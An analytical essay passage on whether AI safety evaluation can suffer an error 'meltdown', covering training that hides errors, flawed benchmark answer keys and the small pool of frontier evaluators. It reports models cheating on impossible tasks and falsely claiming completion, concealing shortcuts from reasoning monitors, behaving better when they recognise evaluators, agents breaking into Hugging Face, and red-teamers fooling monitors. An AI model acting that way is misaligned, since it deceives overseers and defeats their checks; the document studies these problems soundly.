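*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers what this could do to safety research. It examines a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to show that the next generation of agents is safe. Much of that research involves judgments that people make unreliably, such as how far a result from a small, artificial test applies to a real system. If people reward an agent for research that looks right to them, the agent learns to avoid the mistakes they notice but has no incentive to avoid the ones they miss.

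Suppose an agent makes 100 errors before training and reviewers catch 80 of them. If training removes 90 percent of the errors that reviewers can catch and none of the others, 28 errors remain, and reviewers miss 20 of them. The agent makes far fewer errors, but the share that escapes review has risen from 20 to 71 percent. Someone who judged the agent by the errors found in review would think its errors had fallen by 90 percent, when they had fallen by 72 percent.

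Natural selection can sort mutations in a similar way, as it did in mammoths, where it removed the worst mutations and left the mild ones. But removing severe mutations does not make new ones milder. Training, by contrast, can increase the number of hidden errors, because a model gets the same reward for hiding a fault as for correcting it, and hiding it may be easier to learn.

Bowkis and colleagues also describe how hidden errors could spread. Agents may eventually design the measures that other agents try to improve, and a flaw in such a measure would affect all the research built on it. Because each generation of agents would help to judge the next, one mistaken verdict could also allow a flawed agent to make later verdicts.

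### Hiding errors instead of correcting them

Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever the reasoning it writes before answering mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and the developer may not be able to tell which has happened.

If the model took 40 shortcuts in 100 tasks before the penalty and mentioned 30 of them, but mentions only 10 afterwards, the number it mentions has fallen by two-thirds. The total has halved to 20 if the model still takes 10 shortcuts that it doesn't mention, but it is still 40 if the model now takes 30 that it doesn't mention.

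This was a single run, and the penalty applied to what the model wrote, so the model could easily avoid the penalty by saying less about a shortcut. A penalty based on reliable detection of the shortcut itself might have had a different effect. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Camouflage is a closer biological analogy for this behaviour than mutational meltdown. Birds eat the moths they can see, so over generations the moths become harder to find. The moths are thriving, and only the birds' ability to detect them has declined. Random mutation may need many generations to produce camouflage, whereas training could push a single model towards concealment.

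### Could evaluators keep errors visible?

Bowkis and colleagues concede that reviewers still catch plenty of errors in current models, and add that misbehaving models often state their intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such tasks in 29 percent of cases. Training had evidently not hidden this behaviour from the companies' own tests. Bowkis and colleagues expect detection to become harder as agents take on work that is difficult to check, but they offer no experiment to support this prediction.

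Their argument is also much weaker where someone can check the answer. An agent that writes a mathematical proof gains nothing from persuasive wording if a computer verifies every step. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* therefore suggests using automatic measures of performance to decide which AI programs to copy, so that deceiving people would bring no advantage. But it acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in those measures. Automatic checks would also be of limited use for the judgments that concern Bowkis and colleagues, since nobody knows how to score them objectively.

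Ordinary science has often recovered from errors that reviewers missed, because later experiments exposed them. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but doubt that safety researchers can wait for such corrections. A mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. Their argument is strongest for a system that could do irreversible harm. Evaluators of less capable systems can still discover what they missed when those systems fail in use.

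Developers can also keep some evaluators' verdicts out of training, so that the model can't adapt to those evaluators directly. If a developer uses the held-out verdicts to decide which model to release, that choice can still favor errors the evaluators miss, but choosing the best of ten candidates gives far fewer opportunities for this than training on thousands of verdicts. The protection weakens if the held-out evaluators share the blind spots of those used in training, as AI evaluators often do.

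The number of different reviewers therefore matters more when developers train against them. Suppose three reviewers each independently miss 20 percent of errors. Only 0.8 percent of errors get past all three, but if one is removed, 4 percent get past the other two. Training against those two could then increase the number of errors that both miss, so a comparison made before training would underestimate the harm from removing one.

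This would satisfy the condition that a smaller pool removes errors less well, but the errors would still have to shrink the pool. Hidden errors make reviewers look successful, which gives nobody an obvious reason to leave. They could still shrink the pool indirectly if a developer saw that a team had stopped finding faults, decided its work was no longer needed and cut its budget. The next model would then face fewer reviewers and could hide more errors. That would be a true feedback loop, but for now it is a conjecture.

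Part of the conjecture is testable. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that are hard for an ordinary reviewer but easy for an expert. Researchers could train copies of one model against one, two or four ordinary reviewers, then have experts, whose verdicts must not be used in training, count the errors that remained. If the copies trained against fewer reviewers made more errors that only the experts could find, a small pool would be letting hidden errors grow.

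## Errors in the tests that evaluators share

Most evaluators download at least some of their tests as benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with answer keys. The key may be a list of reference answers or a program that checks a model's work. Every team gets an exact copy, so a mistake in the key can reach all of them on the day the benchmark comes out.

### How a wrong answer goes unnoticed

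A faulty answer key can reward the weaker of two models. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a maths problem whose answer is 6. The program that prepared the key copied the wrong number from the worked solution and recorded 12. The model Qwen3-32B answered 6 in all 20 attempts and scored zero, while the smaller Qwen3-8B answered 12 every time and got full marks. Someone who hadn't read the question would see nothing odd in those scores.

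Very high scores can also hide faults in a test. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that about 10.5 percent of the labels in a popular collection of scanned documents are wrong, yet one published score on it is 98.8 percent. If the test set has the same share of wrong labels, a model can score that high only by reproducing at least 89 percent of the wrong labels. It presumably learned to do so from training examples with the same mistakes.

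One faulty program can produce many wrong answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines a test of tax calculations whose answer key came from a program that omitted the rule that a certain amount can't fall below zero. Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 answers.

Errors in an answer key become easier to notice as models improve. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers in a test's key are wrong, and models never give those wrong answers.

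| Sound questions the model gets right | Questions marked wrong | Share of these caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 430 | 12% |
| 95% | 98 | 51% |
| 99% | 60 | 84% |

Someone who looked through the first model's failures would mostly find real mistakes and might reasonably stop looking. Most of the third model's failures would come from faults in the test.

### MMLU

MMLU, published in 2021, is a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Students helped collect the questions from free online sources. Developers used the exam for years to compare language models. In 2023 a YouTube channel and a blogger pointed out wrong answers in it. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) then measured how common such errors were. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each subject, tracing them to their original sources where they could. From these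 checks, the paper estimated that 6.49 percent of the whole exam, or roughly 900 questions, had a wrong answer, unclear wording or some other fault.

In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty. Many of the errors came from careless copying. In some chemistry questions, part of the question had become option A, and option D was missing. In one logic question, the answer key marked one formula correct and an equivalent formula wrong.

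The errors also affected rankings. In virology, one Llama model rose from 16th place to joint first when only sound questions counted. That change in rank overstates the effect, because only 43 sound questions remained and one correct answer separated the joint leaders from the models tied for fifth.

Outsiders found these errors about two years after publication, and nobody estimated their number for another year. AI models were not much help at the time, since the most sensitive method Gema and colleagues tried caught about 84 percent of faulty questions but also flagged many sound ones. They published their findings as a separate test, MMLU-Redux, and did not replace the answers in the original. Some errors also survived in MMLU-Pro, a harder exam partly built from MMLU. These errors probably had little effect on scores at first, since *MMLU-Pro* (2024) attributes only 2 percent of GPT-4o's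 mistakes to faulty annotation.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software. Each task describes a problem that programmers once solved in a public project. The answer key is a set of automatic checks that the model doesn't see, and the model's code must pass all of them.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to improve on an older test, SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* already identified one fault to remove as overly specific checks, which can reject correct solutions. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500.

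Many faulty tasks got through anyway, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported 18 months later. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but that name did not appear in the task description. Another task's description covered only one problem, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.

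The Decoder, a technology news site, misreported the 59.4 percent as a share of the whole test. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4 percent of the 500, though the 362 tasks that the engineers didn't examine may include more.

Leaked answers helped hide the flaws, because the original fixes were public and some were in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an option called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the option from a later version of the software. If every model had failed all 82 flawed tasks, scores would have stopped rising at about 84 percent, and someone might have investigated sooner.

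In this case the test's own publisher found the errors, partly through a model's repeated failures. It then abandoned the test instead of repairing it. The Decoder suggests the publisher may have had a strategic motive, because a leaked test can make rivals' models look better. But the tasks are public, so anyone can check the examples.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of that test's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249. Some of the tasks' checks were too strict, while others let incomplete fixes pass. The best models passed 80.3 percent of all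 the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones.

These faults could have arisen in SWE-Bench Pro independently of its predecessor, because both tests took their tasks from the history of software projects, where programmers write checks for one particular fix and not for every correct one. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports a similar pattern in rankings of AI agents, where correcting one fault leaves in place the conditions that produced it. The biological equivalent is a recurrent mutation, which can arise again after one copy is removed.

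### TheoPhysEval and other physics tests

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for unpublished research calculations whose answers were easy to check but hard to guess. They collected 50, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. To avoid relying on an AI judge, they turned every answer into numbers.

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 questions. At first it seemed to have got several more wrong, but when the physicists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Chandra and colleagues corrected these errors, which comparison with a stronger model's answers had exposed, before publishing the test. After the final runs, an automated check found two questions with unclear conventions, so they changed the answer key to accept each convention the models had used.

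Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can't reveal cases where the expert and the model made the same mistake. Some of the physicists used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes a shared mistake more likely. Having other physicists solve a random sample of the questions without AI could reveal such mistakes.

Faults had lasted longer in physics tests already in use. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), experts examined 308 apparent model errors on six such tests. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to graders that rejected correct answers, and only 19 to the models. One automatic grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6*P*/18.

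Most of the 308 cases came from questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so they don't show how common faults are overall. But the experts rejected 86 of the 202 physics questions they used from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3 percent on the full set and 78.7 percent on the rest after those rejections. On a test of condensed matter physics, the experts repaired 29 of 50 questions and removed one, and the model's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent.

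### Accumulation or late discovery?

The errors in MMLU, SWE-bench Verified and TheoPhysEval seem to date from when each test was created. People found them late, or just in time, but the tests weren't getting worse. A test that nobody edits can't acquire new errors unless the facts it asks about change.

A field could still accumulate errors if each new test contained more of them than the last. This can happen when developers replace a test that has become too easy with one made from the questions that models still fail. In the earlier example, if a new test were made from the 95 percent model's failures, its answer key would be wrong for about half the questions.

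*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from 2012 that researchers still use to test image recognition. About 11 percent of the labels in its 50,000-image test set are wrong. Among the 1,892 photographs that 66 models all failed, 61 percent of the labels are wrong. Each time the filter halved the number of photographs, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. In ImageNet-Hard, a published test built with such a filter, 32 percent of the photographs from ImageNet have no correct label.

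Human inspection may prevent this. The builders of ImageNet-A, another filtered test, had people select clear photographs after the filtering, and Guo estimates that about 10 percent of its labels are wrong, a share no higher than ImageNet's. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) estimates error rates in six later tests at 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's, but it does so by counting cases in which two models agree with each other and not with the label. The highest ratio is for ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because they fool models, so two models could easily agree on a wrong answer. Guo's estimate relies on one person's labels for a sample of photographs, but it is the more direct check.

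Filtering can therefore concentrate errors, but nobody appears to have shown that tests in general are getting worse. The error rates of MMLU and SWE-Bench Pro aren't comparable, because the reviewers looked for different faults in different kinds of task. A fair comparison would use the same method to check random samples from tests of different ages.

### How corrections spread

Unlike a turn of Muller's ratchet, a wrong answer in a test's key doesn't destroy the correct version. A physicist or virologist can still find the right answer by repeating a calculation or checking a textbook. Whoever maintains the test can then correct the master copy. Every team that downloads the corrected test gets an exact copy, so a single edit could remove an error that had reached every evaluator.

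After someone corrects a test, other evaluators still have to adopt the correction. Researchers have been publishing corrected ImageNet labels since 2020, but according to Volkov and colleagues, most work still uses the originals. One reason is probably that new labels would make it harder to compare a model with a decade of published scores. Old scores can also stay wrong after someone repairs the test. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* notes that one leaderboard kept its faulty scores because its maintainers had calculated them only once.

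AI models can also preserve an error. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) asked five models 59 questions about officially corrected documents, such as EU laws. Most answers matched neither version of the text. Of the 127 that matched one, 45 percent gave the uncorrected version. An AI judge could similarly keep applying an old answer key it learned in training.

However, models have become much better at finding faults since Gema's team tested them. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), human reviewers changed 211 labels in a test of word meanings. With the corrected labels, GPT-5.5 gained a mark on 190 of these items and lost one on five, so it had usually been right where the original label was wrong. Models helped choose which labels people reviewed, which may have favoured corrections that models agree with, but people made the final decisions.

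Part of the meltdown loop reverses for checkable tests, because each better model makes their old errors easier to find, even if the number of human examiners stays the same.

### Safety judgments

Someone could settle each of these disputes by repeating a calculation, running some code or looking at a photograph. Safety judgments often can't be checked this way. Suppose the answer key for a safety test counts refusal as the correct response to a question about viruses, and a stronger model answers the question. The model may have correctly recognised that the question is harmless, or it may have the very flaw the test is meant to detect. If evaluators changed the key whenever a capable model disagreed with it, they would gradually replace their own standards with the model's.

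Some parts of a safety test can be checked as reliably as the answer to a physics problem, such as whether an agent deleted a file it had no permission to touch. But even a perfect answer key can't show how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares this problem to Volkswagen's cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Accurate measurements of the exhaust could still give a false picture of how much the cars polluted on the road.

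The essay recommends regular independent reviews and sunset clauses, under which a test expires unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. For a safety test, that would require evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Issues in Science and Technology reports that developers and regulators still collect far less of this evidence than they do pre-release test results.

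## The organisations that evaluate frontier AI

People have to investigate whether a developer's monitoring works, because there is no answer key to check it against. A fairly small group of nonprofits, government institutes and commercial firms does much of the outside investigation of frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. This pool doesn't appear to be shrinking. Its best-known member has far more money and closer access to developers than a year ago, although evaluators complain that they can't keep up with the work.

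### Who is in the pool

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer, and offers a monitoring tool called Watcher. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory led by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, has studied how models treat different users. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluate models for their governments. Commercial evaluators include the consulting company Accenture, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the specialist firm EquiStamp.

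These organisations are small for the job they do. METR lists 27 technical staff and six people in operations, besides its leaders and policy staff. In the wider field, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about how outsiders should work inside AI companies. The signatories include the heads of several testing firms and of a company that insures against AI risks, but many are academics, so the total isn't a count of working evaluators.

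The pool is also geographically narrow. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the first government AI safety institutes concentrated permanent testing capacity in a few high-income countries. It also examined whether organisations had a permanent team, a mandate of several years and their own computing power for testing AI systems used in Africa. None had documented all three, and Kenya's institute came closest with the first two. The main evaluators could therefore miss a fault that appears only in an African language.

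### Growth and workload

In November 2025, METR (2025) told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. The commitments may cover several years, so the total isn't an annual budget. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes new researchers, contractors who became full-time staff and an experienced chief operating officer. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

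METR's work has also changed. The table shows how many reports METR has published, based on its updates and the list in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

| Year | Reports on particular models | Assessments of companies' safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3 | 0 |
| 2025 | 9 | 2 |
| 2026, to 5 November | 2 | 8 |

The fall from nine model reports to two doesn't mean METR is doing less, because assessing a company can take much more effort than testing one model. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered the internal models and practices of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

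The workload seems to be growing faster. Some testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Testers often share one connection to the model, so they soon reach its usage cap. The tests are also becoming more expensive. A client asked EquiStamp for a harder cybersecurity test that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, names METR, Apollo Research and CAISI as evaluators that lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

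These accounts don't measure the gap, and they come largely from evaluators, who would benefit from more money and access. But the accounts come from several organisations and fit the move towards larger assessments. If the pool's staff grew by half while its work doubled, each task would get a quarter less staff time. Errors could then escape more often even though the pool was growing. For this to become a meltdown, the escaped errors would also have to reduce the pool's capacity.

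### Who pays for evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the ICML 2026 conference, examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. The researchers identified which organisation ran each evaluation cited in the cards and who funded that organisation. Developers ran 68 percent of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 others, or just over two per card.

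The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, so there are fewer independent organisations than the number of evaluations suggests. Some of these evaluators receive money from developers whose models they help to test. Their funding comes largely from a small set of foundations, companies and governments.

Some concentration would arise by chance. If 20 evaluators each chose one of 20 funders at random, about seven funders would have no evaluator and others would have several. The researchers found more concentration than chance would produce. The difference was statistically significant, though that doesn't necessarily mean it was large.

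The mapping can include only what people disclose. It would miss a confidential government test, or an evaluation that a developer chose not to cite. It would also miss work that doesn't belong in a system card, such as an assessment of a whole company or METR's three reports on Chinese models, which it produced without the developers' involvement. Developers also leave some of their own tests out of system cards, so the true outside share could be above or below 32 percent. Counting evaluations also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a month of investigation.

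A second mapping, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, went beyond system cards, covering 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial and, in some areas, declining. There may be more outside evaluation of these harms than the system cards suggest.

METR's donors include the UK AI Security Institute (itself an evaluator), foundations such as Pew and Packard, and people at the trading firm Jane Street. Other evaluators do business with developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists work for OpenAI on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, model evaluations for Google DeepMind, and a software benchmark for METR.

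Sharing funders could lead evaluators to choose similar subjects. It also means that one donor's change of priorities could cut several evaluators' budgets in the same year. An article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes how to keep such payments separate from the results. A fund administrator would pay evaluators when they reached agreed milestones, without seeing what they had found, so an evaluator would have no reason to expect a smaller payment for an unwelcome finding.

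### Shared tools and backgrounds

Evaluators increasingly use one another's tools. METR has published Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. Anthropic gave away Petri, which it had used to examine every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs*. In Petri, one AI model puts the model under test through invented scenarios, and an AI judge scores the transcripts for deception and other faults. If many evaluators used Petri with the same judge, they would share that judge's blind spots. An advantage of shared tools is that one fix can reach every user, as with a corrected benchmark.

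Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried that AI could threaten humanity's survival. One of the lead outside investigators of a July 2026 incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. People also move between organisations. For example, an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

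METR's spokesperson answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR takes no money from frontier AI companies and refuses donations from their employees, but it does use a lot of free access to their models. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier labs are well suited to judge what models can do.

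The argument about expertise is reasonable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. Few people outside the labs could fill some of those roles. This scarcity explains why the ties exist, but they could still do harm.

The two criticisms of METR also predict opposite mistakes. Closeness to the companies should make an evaluator too lenient, while a strong prior fear of AI could make it too alarmed. METR's published findings don't fit either description neatly. METR (2026) concluded in May that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the company's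 July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

Funding records and old job titles don't show whether evaluators make the same errors, since people with the same training may catch different faults and strangers may miss the same one. By the formula used earlier for AI judges, five evaluators whose errors had an average correlation of 0.1 would be equivalent to about 3.6 independent evaluators. At a correlation of 0.6, they would be equivalent to only about 1.5. To estimate the correlation, several teams would have to examine the same system without conferring, preferably one in which someone had hidden known faults.

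The Forum's letter is some evidence that the field isn't uniform. Its signatories include Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to change society more slowly than many of his colleagues do, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for forecasting a very fast transformation. They presumably worry about different things. But the signatories don't necessarily test the same models, so they could be more varied than the few teams with access before release.

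### A gap that outside evaluators shared

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them before release. This may be an example of a problem that the outside evaluators all missed. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release. The incident arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it, even if ten more teams had been given the same access.

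The failure came more from a lack of access than from poor judgment, since the evaluators never examined the agents at the stage when the trouble began. The gap was already known. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their release, and Apollo Research cites several earlier warnings. The meltdown analogy concerns blind spots that all the evaluators share, which are worse because no one in the pool knows about them.

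Transluce has found a possible source of error in AI evaluations. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing the user's apparent identity. When the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. The average effects were small. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do so visibly.

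If models also recognise professional evaluators, every team could see unusually good behaviour, whatever its funding or outlook. Chiodo would sample how models behave when they don't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt doubts that random samples of ordinary use are enough, because they can't reveal a problem before it happens. Testing and sampling could complement each other, since the samples would show whether the behaviour seen in tests was typical.

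Outsiders who are new to a system find faults that the developer's staff have missed. In March 2026 a METR researcher finished three weeks of attacks on part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The researcher disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have detected the planned attacks almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. A model that writes out its reasoning would therefore have found this much harder. In October, a METR employee and someone from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring after a similar exercise. These results support the idea that losing outside evaluators would let more errors go unnoticed, although they compare outsiders with a company's staff, not a large outside pool with a small one.

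Evaluators gained influence as a result of the Hugging Face incident, whereas in the last step of a meltdown they would lose work. METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate, Apollo Research's chief executive spoke there, and AI companies promised evaluators closer access. METR also suffered no obvious harm from a mistake of its own. In August 2026, it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models. METR believes they saw no sensitive information, and within seven weeks Anthropic had given a METR team access similar to an employee's.

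Evaluators could instead lose work because they find errors. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side", because companies grant access voluntarily. If a developer dropped evaluators whose findings embarrassed it, selection would remove the most useful evaluators and keep the lenient ones. The pool could get worse in this way even if the evaluators themselves made no more errors than before.

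### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, summarises its three steps. Frontier companies would first give independent evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

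Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outsiders have mostly tested models through the same kind of connection that customers use, while many risks depend on how a company uses a model internally. They say that an evaluator embedded in the company can read internal documents, question staff and follow up unexpected answers, and that the company can better protect its secrets when the work happens on its own systems. They want developers to start by having evaluators assess how internal agents are monitored, what permissions those agents have, and how well the models are aligned.

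In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun this work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who have company equipment and desks. If all six came from METR's listed technical staff, they would make up more than a fifth of it. Teams of that size at five companies would need 30 people, more than the whole list. Embedding gives evaluators a better view but adds work for a pool that already struggles to keep up. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, and has held early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

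The AI Evaluator Forum published its conditions six days after Amodei's essay:

1. No frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact only for limited reasons and for a limited time.
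4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators, whose funding should survive an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

The second condition matters most for errors that evaluators might share, because a company could meet all the others and still rely on one team. The first condition may be difficult for a large consulting company to meet. Accenture, for example, helps businesses and governments use AI, and could fail this condition if much of its income from that work came through its partnership with the developer it was evaluating.

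Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around developers' safety claims, with evaluators trying to verify or disprove each claim and reporting the result publicly. This gives the public something definite to hold a company to. But a developer is unlikely to make a claim about a danger it hasn't thought of, so evaluators would also need time to investigate questions of their own. Inspectors of audit firms would face much the same problem if they relied on the firms' internal risk assessments.

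Closer access could also make evaluators less critical. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk, and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, will find it hard to criticise people who have become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Both points may be right, in which case the conversations that make embedding useful also make it risky. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, and it would also provide a way to detect capture. If newcomers kept finding faults that long-serving evaluators had stopped reporting, capture would be a plausible explanation.

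The first results suggest that redaction is a more immediate problem than friendship. Amodei promised evaluators freedom from editorial control, but Anthropic kept the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information. Anthropic cannot remove findings just because they are unfavourable. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe which important evidence was missing.

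Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Another evaluator might have interpreted it differently but can't do so from the published version. Outsiders are therefore least able to correct METR's mistakes where METR has the best access. A second embedded team could examine the same evidence without making it public, which is another reason to want more than one such team.

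### State laws on AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, three days before Amodei's essay, California's governor signed two laws on outside assessment. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the text and history of the first. That law requires a state agency to act by January 2028 on choosing and regulating "independent verification organisations", which must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency will consult working groups on standards, and the chosen organisations will report to it and to the legislature every year.

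The second law, AB 1405, requires California to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). After that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" audit, meaning an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Voluntary research on a model's abilities seems to fall outside that definition. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would be setting its own rules while national and international standards were still developing.

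Under an early version of SB 813, if someone sued over an injury caused by a certified AI system, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. This would have increased demand for evaluators, but it would also have made lenient evaluators valuable to developers. The final law has no such provision.

Illinois has created demand for evaluators more directly. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that a law signed there in July requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The number of qualified people can't grow as quickly as the law creates demand for them, so evaluators may at first have to hire from one another and from the labs. That would spread a limited group of people across more organisations, so adding auditing organisations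 wouldn't necessarily add independent judgment.

California's registry could still provide a count of auditors that doesn't depend on who signs letters or appears in system cards. It would be more useful if the state also recorded why auditors left, such as losing their registration over poor work, losing clients after an unwelcome finding, or taking better-paid jobs at the companies they used to audit.

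## How the cases compare, and where the analogy breaks

The table compares the main cases with the six conditions for a meltdown. "Yes" means that a case meets the condition.

| Case | 1. New errors keep arriving | 2. Successors inherit them | 3. Small pools remove fewer | 4. Errors shrink the pool | 5. No outside correction | 6. Errors are mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory yeast | Yes | Yes | Not measured | Yes | Yes | Partly |
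| Wrangel mammoths | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| Florida panthers | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | No | Partly |
| Henrich's toolmakers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Greenlandic and Scots Wikipedia | Yes | Unclear | Mixed evidence | No sign | No | Partly |
| US audit firms | Yes | Unclear | No sign | Once | No | Mostly |
| Panels of AI judges | Yes | Sometimes | Slightly | No sign | Varies | Yes |
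| AI models trained on AI output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Varies | Yes |
| Shared benchmarks | Only in new tests | Yes | Unclear | No sign | No | Yes |
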